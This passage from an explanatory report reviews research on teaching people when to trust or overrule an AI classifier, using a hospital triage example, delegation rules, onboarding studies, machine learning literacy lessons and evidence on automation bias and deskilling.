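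People don't always do better than the classifier on unfamiliar cases. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, handing the out-of-distribution biographies to people would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. The participants were online workers, and experts might have done better, but a hospital should check this with its own staff. Handing over unfamiliar cases also requires a detector that recognises them, and the skin-image results suggest that it would miss many subtle ones.

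### Writing rules for where to trust the model

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes an approach in which people look at how a model behaves on their own data and write rules in advance for where to trust it. This doesn't require a separate estimate for each case. The researchers tested the approach in content moderation, where there are too many comments for people to review individually.

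A model trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia had an F1 of about 0.8 on new Wikipedia comments but about 0.6 on Reddit comments. Acting only on confident predictions did not solve the problem. Even when the model reported only comments that scored at least 0.93, its precision on Reddit (the share of reported comments that were toxic) was only 58%.

The researchers recruited 240 online workers and analysed the results of 234. Each worker searched the comments and wrote at least ten keyword rules. For three quarters of the workers, the system reported a comment if it contained the keyword and the model classified it as toxic. For the others, who wrote manual rules, the system reported every comment containing the keyword.

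Delegation rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both sites. On Wikipedia they also beat the manual rules, so people and the model did better together than either did alone. They did not beat the manual rules on Reddit, where limiting a weak model to the areas it handled better improved it, but not enough to justify using it instead of a simple list of words.

Some workers also saw a list of the words that most often influenced the model. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their combined rules had lower precision than the manual ones. One likely reason is that the list included a common swear word that usually signals an attack when used on Wikipedia but often doesn't on Reddit.

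The study did not count toxic comments that fell outside the rules. Moderators may tolerate such gaps, but a hospital can't ignore patients no rule covers, so nurses would have to assess them without the classifier. A triage rule might show the classifier's advice only for patients under 80 who arrive from home. Unlike a confidence threshold, such a rule is something staff can read, discuss and test on labelled local cases. The Reddit workers had no labels to test their rules on, so they had to judge from the comments alone where the model was going wrong.

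## Teaching users where a particular model fails

Unlike the Reddit workers, a hospital with labelled local cases can directly find where its classifier fails. It can then teach its nurses about these failures during onboarding, the training they receive before they start working with the model.

Users can learn where to be careful with a model until developers fix its failures. Fixing them would be better, but it isn't always possible. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that fixing one failure often causes others, and that the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find.

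### From errors to lessons

Onboarding of this kind has six steps:

1. Collect labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and mark the ones it gets wrong.
2. Find groups of cases in which the errors cluster, such as patients who arrive from nursing homes.
3. Describe each group in words that a nurse can apply on the ward.
4. Turn each description into a rule, such as "assess nursing-home patients yourself".
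5. Let nurses practise on real cases, and tell them after each one whether they were right and whether the classifier was.
6. Test them on further cases without feedback.

Nurses can remember only a few rules, so the hospital has to choose which groups to teach. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for this:

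coverage = wrong cases in the group / all wrong cases

error ratio = wrong cases in the group / right cases in the group.

Suppose the second hospital labels 1,000 patients and finds that the triage classifier is wrong about 144 of them. These invented groups overlap:

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived from a nursing home | 80 | 120 | 56% | 0.67 |
| Arrived at night | 45 | 255 | 31% | 0.18 |
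| Over 100 years old | 3 | 1 | 2% | 3.00 |
| All patients | 144 | 856 | 100% | 0.17 |

The nursing-home group is worth teaching because it contains more than half of the errors and the classifier is wrong for 40% of the patients in it. A rule about night arrivals would cover nearly a third of the errors, but the classifier does about as well at night as at other times, so the rule would mostly make nurses doubt correct advice. The rule about centenarians is sound but would rarely apply.

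Stringham and colleagues consider a group suitable for teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They add that in medical diagnosis, a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four, might justify a warning.

Neither measure accounts for how well the user would do without the classifier. If nurses judge 75% of nursing-home patients correctly and the classifier judges only 60% correctly, the nurses should overrule it. If the nurses were correct for only 50%, overruling it would do harm, and the hospital would have to tell them to call a doctor instead.

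### Teaching by selected examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, take the user's own ability into account when choosing lessons. For each labelled case, they compare the person's expected loss with the AI's, and whichever has the lower loss should decide the case. They then look for a small set of examples that would teach people to make this choice.

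Selecting the examples requires a model of how people learn. In this model, a person starts with a habit, such as leaving a case to the AI when unsure. Each teaching example replaces that habit for cases similar enough to it, so someone who has seen the AI fail on a question about football will distrust it on similar questions. If a new case is close to several examples, the person follows the majority, giving the most similar ones the most weight. If it is close to none, the person falls back on the old habit.

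The algorithm adds one example at a time. At each step it tries every remaining case with every possible distance, and keeps the pair that most reduces the total loss. A further condition is that a chosen share of the cases within that distance must call for the same decision. If all of them do, and people learn as assumed, the loss after m lessons satisfies

L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(best) + (1/e) · L(untaught),

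where "best" is the best possible set of m lessons and e is about 2.718. Suppose untaught users make 30 errors per 100 cases and the best set of lessons would reduce that to 10. The algorithm's lessons would then leave at most about 17.

The method depends heavily on knowing where users make mistakes. In one simulation, users who had seen 30 examples were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than an ideal division of the work. When the method had no information about the users' own errors, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points with no teaching. A hospital should therefore record what its nurses decide without the model before it designs their lessons.

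Mozannar and colleagues then taught real people to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI. The questions fell into 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. In each of nine lessons, participants answered a question, then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and whether they or the AI should have decided. They then saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, which showed what kinds of questions the lesson applied to. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words.

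The test had 15 questions, and participants could answer each one or leave it to the AI. Fifty people had taken the lessons and 50 had not. Scores out of 100 measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the right one:

| | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions that participants answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions that participants left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

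Teaching made no difference overall. Taught participants were better at recognising questions they should answer themselves, but worse at choosing which to leave to the AI. The comparison put them at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Untaught participants could choose the AI's answer whenever it matched their own, which would raise their score on those questions.

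The half of the taught participants whose rules named the right topics scored 62.8, and the other half scored 53.5. Some in the lower-scoring half wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The difference in scores may be partly due to careful workers both writing better rules and answering more questions correctly. Even so, the lesson needs changing because half of the participants misunderstood it, and the obvious change is to give people the rule instead of asking them to work it out.

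### Finding and describing the groups automatically

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee et al., 2023) automated that step with an algorithm called IntegrAI. It starts from records of what people answer alone and when they use the AI's answer if they have it. It then looks for groups of cases in which people's present habits make them less accurate. These differ from groups in which the AI often fails, because if people already ignore the AI on blurred pictures, a lesson about blurred pictures won't make them more accurate.

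The algorithm first turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases lie close together. A region is the set of cases within some distance of a centre. The distance can give some of the numbers more weight than others, and it also takes in the AI's advice. For each region the algorithm considers two rules, "use the AI" and "ignore the AI", and calculates the gain

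G = Σ (loss under the present habit − loss under the rule),

summed over the cases in the region. If people now make 15 errors on the 50 cases in a region and would make six by always using the AI, the gain is nine. The algorithm adjusts the centre, distance and weights to make the gain as large as possible, with limits on the region's size and a requirement that most of its cases call for the same rule. It then keeps the region if the gain is large enough and looks for the next one.

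A language model writes the descriptions by summarising what distinguishes 15 cases inside the region from five outside, based on their captions. The algorithm then finds the outside case that best fits the summary and the inside case that fits it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new summary. In one example, the region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first summary didn't mention that the highways were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. The algorithm then added a picture of a busy street at night as a counterexample, and later summaries described the highway as uncongested.

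Participants first read a card describing the AI's purpose, training data and accuracy, overall and for several kinds of case. They then took one lesson per region, in which they judged a case, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw the region's description, the recommended rule and more examples. They repeated any lesson in which they had judged the case wrongly.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an object-detection network. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, with help from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. About 50 people took part in each condition with road images. Accuracy was as follows:

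| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons and with the rules on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, rules on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests. People who had taken the lessons also did better than either people or the AI alone, which looks like complementary performance, but the study tested only the difference from people without lessons for significance. The lessons had no effect on accuracy on the exam questions.

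It is less clear that the traffic-light rules caused the improvement. Another group saw no descriptions but practised with feedback on examples from regions that a different algorithm had found. Their accuracy was 80.4%, which is 2.2 points below the full lessons, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so practice alone could explain most of the improvement. The descriptions were also vague. One was "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car.

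Even the precise statements on the card were hard to use. According to the card, the AI was right on 62% of images with one to four traffic lights and 86% of images with none. A driver can know which figure applies only after looking for the traffic lights, which already completes the task.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants at the exam questions that the lessons could add little. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some of these indicated that the question had no clear answer. All participants, including those who took no lessons, had read the card, so the comparison doesn't measure what they learned from it.

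### Testing descriptions known to be true

If vague descriptions were the problem, accurate ones should work better. Cabrera and colleagues tested this with "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. They invented the AI's answers, so they knew every description was true. They also showed each description next to the cases it applied to, so participants did not have to remember it or recognise where it applied.

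The 225 participants judged hotel reviews as genuine or fake, sorted satellite images into ten types, or identified ten species of bird. Each person saw 30 cases, and the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in the other. In the review task, the difficult groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and messages such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

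People given the AI's answers and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 points on birds. They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time. But the study doesn't show that adding descriptions helps more than giving people only the AI's answers, because the overall difference between those two conditions was not significant in any task.

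The descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six difficult groups, which contained two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone. The descriptions removed that harm, since participants could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look.

Participants couldn't judge the reviews well themselves, and the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy in the difficult groups. Their average accuracy with descriptions was below the AI's own 73%. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who knew that the AI was right 20% of the time could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. A participant who did that in both difficult groups and followed the AI elsewhere would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues think participants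 didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A message recommending the opposite answer might have worked better.

Accuracy on reviews did rise in the ordinary cases, which had no message. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that warning people about some cases makes them more willing to rely on the AI for the rest. Participants with descriptions also improved with practice, by about 0.6 points per review and 0.3 points per bird. Their ratings of how much they trusted the AI and how helpful it was did not change, so a survey of those opinions alone would not have shown these improvements.

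Drawing on earlier research, Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be few, simple and actionable. A description is actionable if users can tell from it both whether to overrule the AI and how. The results suggest that being actionable matters most.

### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

Stringham and colleagues returned to the exam questions to find out why the teaching had gone wrong. GPT-3.5 might have had no patterns of failure worth teaching, IntegrAI's descriptions of those patterns might have been poor, or the researchers might have measured the wrong outcome.

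The researchers first looked for patterns using the labels that came with the questions. In mathematics, all five MMLU subjects had an error ratio above 0.5 for GPT-3.5. In health, two subjects did, covering 36.7% of the errors. The researchers also used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. Five skills passed the threshold for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6% of its errors. Only one did for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2%.

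So patterns existed, though a better model had fewer of them. All the language models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and the errors of current ones may be even harder to group. The mathematics result also shows a weakness of a fixed threshold. If every subject qualifies, users learn only to avoid the model for mathematics, which they could probably work out without an algorithm.

Next, they tested whether automatic methods could recover these known patterns. Another language model scored each method's descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its scores agreed closely with a person's. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25 and averaged about 2.9 in its basic form. The simplest method, which gave a language model all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, did best. It averaged about 3.6, with a best score of 4.47 on MMLU mathematics.

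A score of 3 usually means that the description leaves out something important. IntegrAI described abstract algebra as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could apply to most of mathematics. A user who learned this description would distrust the model too widely. The scores also don't penalize false patterns, so a method could describe every known failure and add several imaginary ones without losing marks.

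Finally, Stringham and colleagues switched from measuring how many questions people answered correctly to measuring whether people could anticipate the model's errors. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 exam questions whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the 2023 study and judged the same questions again.

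Eighteen of the 20 participants improved. The average gain was large compared with the spread between participants (a standardised difference of 0.88) and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0009). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, while the others gained 11.

But the lessons also misled people about some subjects:

| Subject | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
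|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that match no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned the first two subjects almost by name. None mentioned moral scenarios, but one described the model as good at sociology, and participants seem to have applied that lesson to ethics. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. A nurse could make the same mistake by applying a rule about nursing homes to patients from a rehabilitation clinic.

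The overall gain is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. The scoring also followed the taught guidelines, so it partly measured whether people had learned the lesson rather than whether the lesson was true. Five of the 20 questions appear to have matched no description, and the right answer to these was "uncertain", which participants could hardly have known before the lessons. The rise from 0% to 63% on those questions would add about 16 points to the average score, which could be most of the gain.

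### What anticipating an error is worth

Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy again. The contrast between better anticipation and unchanged accuracy therefore comes from two studies with different participants, but there is a simple reason to expect it. If users follow a rule to decide a group of cases themselves, team accuracy changes by

(share of cases in the group) × (person's accuracy − model's accuracy),

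compared with always following the model. For the nursing-home rule, this is 0.2 × (75% − 60%), or 3 points.

People working alone were right on 53% of the exam questions. Suppose that a taught group contains a fifth of the questions and that GPT-3.5 is right on 50% of them. Following the rule perfectly would then raise accuracy by 0.6 points, far too little to detect in a comparison with a standard error of more than 2 points.

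People may gain little accuracy by rejecting a model's bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw a model's two most likely answers to each question. When the model was wrong, participants who adopted its suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, and those who rejected it were right 28.9% of the time.

Anticipating an error is therefore most useful when the user has another source of help or information. A nurse who distrusts the classifier can call a doctor or order another blood test, which the participants in these experiments could not do. Measuring both anticipation and team accuracy shows whether the lessons have failed or whether users lack a better alternative. To measure anticipation fairly, a hospital should compare the nurses' predictions with the classifier's real errors on new patients.

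### When the data shift again

The main objection to teaching rules is that they come from past data, so another shift can make them false. Suppose the triage classifier does badly on nursing-home patients because their blood results usually arrive late. The nursing homes then start sending results in advance, and the classifier becomes correct for 90% of these patients. Nurses who still overrule it are correct for 75%, so a rule that used to raise team accuracy by 3 points now lowers it by 3 points, and it does more harm if the nurses have learned it well.

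None of the four onboarding studies changed the data between teaching and testing. The road photographs came from one dataset, and Stringham and colleagues reused the same questions. The 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues came closest to testing a change, because two of its 11 topics did not appear in the lessons. On those topics, taught participants scored 70.9 and untaught ones 72.9. When taught participants left a question to the AI, they scored 43.0 on the new topics and 51.4 on the familiar ones. Neither difference was significant, since there were few such questions. These comparisons also test what people do without a rule, whereas a shift may leave them with a wrong rule.

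Which rules need rechecking depends partly on the type of shift. Under covariate shift, the classifier's error rate on a given kind of record stays the same. If the share of nursing-home patients doubles to 40% and they are otherwise similar, the group's error ratio remains 0.67 while its coverage rises from 56% to 77%, so the rule still holds and matters more.

Label shift can change the error ratio. The triage classifier raised 90 false alarms and 90 correct ones at the developers' hospital, a ratio of 1, but 98 false and 18 correct at the second hospital, a ratio of 5.4. A rule such as "half of the alarms are false" therefore becomes out of date as soon as prevalence changes, and after a concept shift any rule may be wrong.

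None of these experiments compares rules that last with rules that don't, but a rule will presumably last as long as the cause of the errors does. A classifier that never receives a patient's smoking history will keep missing what that history would reveal, even if the mix of patients changes. But a rule that the classifier does badly at night, with no known reason, may reflect a laboratory delay that ends next month.

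It helps to teach users the reason for a rule along with the rule itself, so they can recognize when it no longer applies. A nurse who learns that "blood results from nursing homes arrive late, so assess these patients yourself" can stop following the rule once the results arrive on time. Automatic methods can't supply the reason, because they describe what the failures have in common and not what causes them. Someone who knows the ward has to add it.

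A shift can also create failures that no rule covers. People would be less likely to notice these failures if they rely more on the AI wherever they see no warning, which is the second effect that Cabrera and colleagues describe. General lessons about how machine learning fails might make them more alert.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer quiz questions together with AI, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed as the work goes on, instead of only giving them a summary beforehand. On a ward, this record would lag by however long diagnoses take to arrive, but it would take little work to keep for the few groups that have rules. About 80 labelled nursing-home patients would usually be enough, by the earlier sample-size formula, to detect a rise in the classifier's accuracy from 60% to the nurses' own 75%. The hospital should withdraw the rule when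 it detects that rise, and recheck every rule after an update to the model.

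## Teaching users about machine learning errors in general

Rules about a particular classifier cover only the failures that someone has already found. When a distribution shift creates new failures, nurses have to recognise them on their own, which is easier if they know why classifiers fail on unfamiliar data. Researchers call this kind of teaching "machine learning literacy".

### What a general lesson can cover

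A short lesson for the nurses at the second hospital might explain that the triage classifier learned from patients at one hospital in certain years. It labels every patient, even those unlike any in its training data, and can do so with high confidence. Some of the patterns it uses may have merely coincided with the illness in that data. It has access only to the patient's record.

A nurse who understands this can work out cases that no rule mentions. Suppose a new dialysis clinic sends its blood results in different units. A rule about nursing homes doesn't help, but a nurse who knows that the classifier doesn't check the units of the numbers it receives has reason to doubt its advice about these patients, but not about anyone else.

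Other shifts are not visible in individual patients. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, each flagged patient looks like the flagged patients of the year before. If the hospital revises its coding manual, the nurse has to hear about the revision before she can suspect the codes. So nurses who have learned general lessons about errors also need someone to tell them what has changed.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching users how AI systems work and where they fail, in a form suited to what they already know. Its examples come from language models, whose users are often unaware that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. The paper adds that everyday users may not know what a benchmark score of 85% means for them, and that people make errors when they generalise about what a model can do.

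Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how teaching people without specialist training about machine learning affects their reliance on it. An experiment on such lessons needs to measure how often people follow right and wrong advice on both familiar and shifted cases. Researchers can then tell whether people have learned to recognise shifted cases, which would lower reliance only on those cases, or have only become more cautious, which would lower reliance just as much on familiar ones.

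### Discrimination and distrust

A lesson about errors can make users better at telling right advice from wrong, or it can just make them follow less advice. Suppose the triage classifier is right for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse follows 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Here are her four counts before any lesson and after two possible ones:

| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, rejected | Wrong advice, followed | Wrong advice, rejected | Team accuracy |
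|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 720 | 80 | 140 | 60 | 78.0% |
| After learning general distrust | 648 | 152 | 126 | 74 | 72.2% |
| After learning to discriminate | 710 | 90 | 64 | 136 | 84.6% |

If she learns general distrust, she overrules a random tenth of the advice she used to follow. After either lesson, she follows the advice for 774 patients, down from 860, so a hospital can't tell from that total which lesson she learned. It has to count how often she follows right advice and how often she follows wrong advice.

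General distrust of a classifier rarely improves a user's accuracy. At these rates, overruling at random would raise her accuracy only if the classifier were wrong for more than 56% of patients. Teaching her to tell wrong predictions from correct ones would raise it once the classifier was wrong for about 3%.

Many experiments record the user's own answer before showing the model's advice, which allows two more precise measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which users switch to the model's answer when their own was wrong and the model's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their own answer when it was right and the model's was wrong. General distrust of the model lowers relative AI reliance and raises relative self-reliance, whereas getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect raises self-reliance without lowering AI reliance much.

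*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes the opposite of general distrust. Forty-six physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy was 82.6% with it and 70.8% without it. They accepted both right and wrong advice more often when it came with a supporting citation. Relative AI reliance was 77% with such a citation and 34% otherwise, while relative self-reliance was 35% and 92%. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so they may have been more likely to say it did when they already found the answer plausible. Either way, teaching doctors to follow advice with a supporting source would not have protected them well.

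Some users can recognize unsafe recommendations without special training. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated ward, physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop all the unsafe ones. A colleague's intervention persuaded a minority of them to follow an unsafe recommendation. The researchers think a short briefing on the system's benefits and limits could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

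### Learning by debugging

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance*, tested a more active lesson, in which users looked for faults in a model's reasoning. They thought this might teach users to judge each piece of advice for themselves.

The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews before the lesson and ten after it. The model was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set, but participants didn't know this.

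In between came eight more reviews. In the debugging groups, participants corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the model's answer was right. The program then told them whether it was, and which highlights they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Across the three debugging groups, the averages were:

| | Before debugging | After debugging |
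|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Agreement with the model | 68% | 66% |
| Switching to the model's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | 61% |

If the lesson had taught participants to tell the model's right advice from its wrong advice, relative self-reliance should have risen. Instead, participants took less of the right advice and were no better at resisting the wrong advice. This is slightly worse than general distrust, which would have led them to reject more wrong advice too. However, relative self-reliance is a noisy measure here, because the model gave each participant only two wrong answers per set.

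Of these changes, only the fall in accuracy was statistically significant across the debugging groups combined, and debugging may not have caused it. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all four groups, including the control group, they found no significant difference. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could have made people less accurate with or without the lesson. The safest conclusion is that debugging brought no benefit and may have reduced reliance.

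He and colleagues suspect that participants saw the model's weaknesses too early. One group saw the model's wrong answers and uninformative highlights first, and its right answers and informative highlights last. The group's relative AI reliance fell from 43% to 29%, although a follow-up test did not confirm that drop. In the group that saw the cases in the opposite order, 14 of 60 people later did at least about as well as the model without simply copying it, compared with 11 of 57 in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

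The choice of practice cases may matter more than their order. The model was wrong on half of the eight debugging cases but only a fifth of the others, so anyone who assumed the debugging cases were representative would have trusted the model too little. In four of the eight, the highlights also gave no real help in finding the right answer, so participants could learn from those four cases that the model makes mistakes but not how to recognize them.

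The participants had also started with too little trust in the model. On average, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight, and that they had got about 6.6 right with its help. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes from a series of studies that people can rely too much on AI because they misjudge its competence, and too little because they misjudge their own. Before teaching people about errors, a hospital should find out which of these mistakes they are making. For these participants, learning that the model was right on eight reviews in ten might have been more useful than a lesson on its faults.

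### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Clinicians know more about their patients than online workers know about hotel reviews, and hospitals can train them for longer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

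The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they chose. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT and that the physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

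The newsletter AI-Rx reports an average score of 84.9% for the group given error-free AI advice and a score 14 percentage points lower for the group whose advice contained errors. For the leading diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points. The newsletter describes this as harm from exposure to AI, but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the harm from wrong advice compared with right advice.

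AI-Rx also concludes that automation bias "isn't an education problem". That doesn't follow, since every physician had taken the course. Without it, the gap might have been 25 points or the same 14. The trial does show that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice, which matters to hospitals considering relying on such a course for safety.

To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others not to, then give each group both right and wrong advice. Suppose untrained doctors scored 85% with right advice and 65% with wrong advice, and trained doctors scored 80% and 75%. The course would have cut the gap from 20 points to 5, as intended. But if 10% of the advice were wrong, trained doctors would average 79.5% and untrained doctors 83%. Trained doctors would do better only if more than a third of the advice were wrong. Researchers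 who gave only wrong advice would miss the trained doctors' lower accuracy with right advice.

Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 licensed physicians between December 2024 and May 2025. All of them had received AI training that included language models, so this trial also can't separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the tool.

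### Warnings and experience

A warning costs much less than a course. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a general warning reduced the bias that people picked up from a faulty AI. The experiments showed no sign that the warning worked better against false alarms than against missed cases. But the participants were not medical experts, and the two kinds of error may have mattered about equally to them in a simulated task, whereas a nurse knows that missing a case can be far worse. A warning that applies equally to every patient also doesn't help her choose which advice to doubt, so a hospital should check that it doesn't simply make staff distrust the AI in general.

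People do not reliably learn about a classifier's errors from experience, even when they are doctors who receive feedback. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to a medicine. The physicians could have learned from the results of treatment that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

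Suppose a medicine helps half of all patients, whatever the AI says about them. No single recovery or failure contradicts the AI's classification, so a doctor would have to compare recovery rates in the two groups to notice that the classification is uninformative. In the speed-dating experiments, a screen displayed the tally, and people adjusted how much they relied on the AI. A hospital could likewise show its staff a tally of results for each kind of advice, so they don't have to keep track themselves.

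Expertise in the task itself gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This resembles a model that loses accuracy after users have learned to trust it:

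| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. According to the review, the figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

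In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The qualified radiographers also trusted AI less, so their smaller drop in accuracy may reflect caution as well as skill.

### Whether routine use weakens unaided skill

If expertise protects users, a classifier that gradually weakened their expertise would also make them less able to catch its errors. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using AI for only some patients.

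Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. The doctors were experienced, so the result doesn't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the start.

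*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites a survey in which 80% of 438 students in Austria had used AI for their studies, but warns against treating figures like this as evidence of dependence or impaired reasoning. Researchers would have to test the students without AI to measure either.

A loss of skill can also make a helpful rule harmful. The rule that nurses should assess nursing-home patients themselves raised team accuracy by 3 points because the nurses assessed 75% of those patients correctly, compared with 60% for the classifier. If the nurses' unaided accuracy fell to 65%, the rule would raise team accuracy by only 1 point, and if it fell to 55%, the rule would lower team accuracy. The hospital would not detect either drop by testing the classifier alone.

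Nurses can keep the skill in use by recording their own judgment before they see the advice, at least for some patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment, simulations that include deliberately wrong advice, and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. These recommendations are untested. Assessing first takes time, and nurses who do it may still defer to the advice once they see it, as participants in several of these experiments did.

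### Choosing between the lessons

The lessons differ in what they require from the hospital and in which kinds of shift they could help with. The entries in the last column come mostly from reasoning, because researchers have rarely tested the same lesson under several kinds of shift.

| Lesson | What it teaches | Main cost | Shifts it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for this classifier | Which known groups to check | Labelled local cases, and new ones after each shift | More patients from a known weak group |
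| Why classifiers fail | How to recognise unfamiliar cases | From a short talk to a course of 20 hours or more | New kinds of patient, and changes in equipment or codes that staff hear about |
| General warning | That any advice may be wrong | A few minutes | No particular shift |
| Debugging | How to question the reasons behind advice | Practice cases with checked explanations | Shifts that make the explanation look wrong |
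| Practice with wrong advice | How to hold on to a sound judgment | Staff time and realistic cases | Any shift in which staff can judge the case unaided |

Debugging would not have helped at the hospital that revised its coding manual, because the classifier's explanations did not change. Practice with wrong advice might have helped, but only if nurses could recognise the illness without the code. A nurse cannot learn from any of these lessons that prevalence has changed, so the hospital has to give her the new figure.

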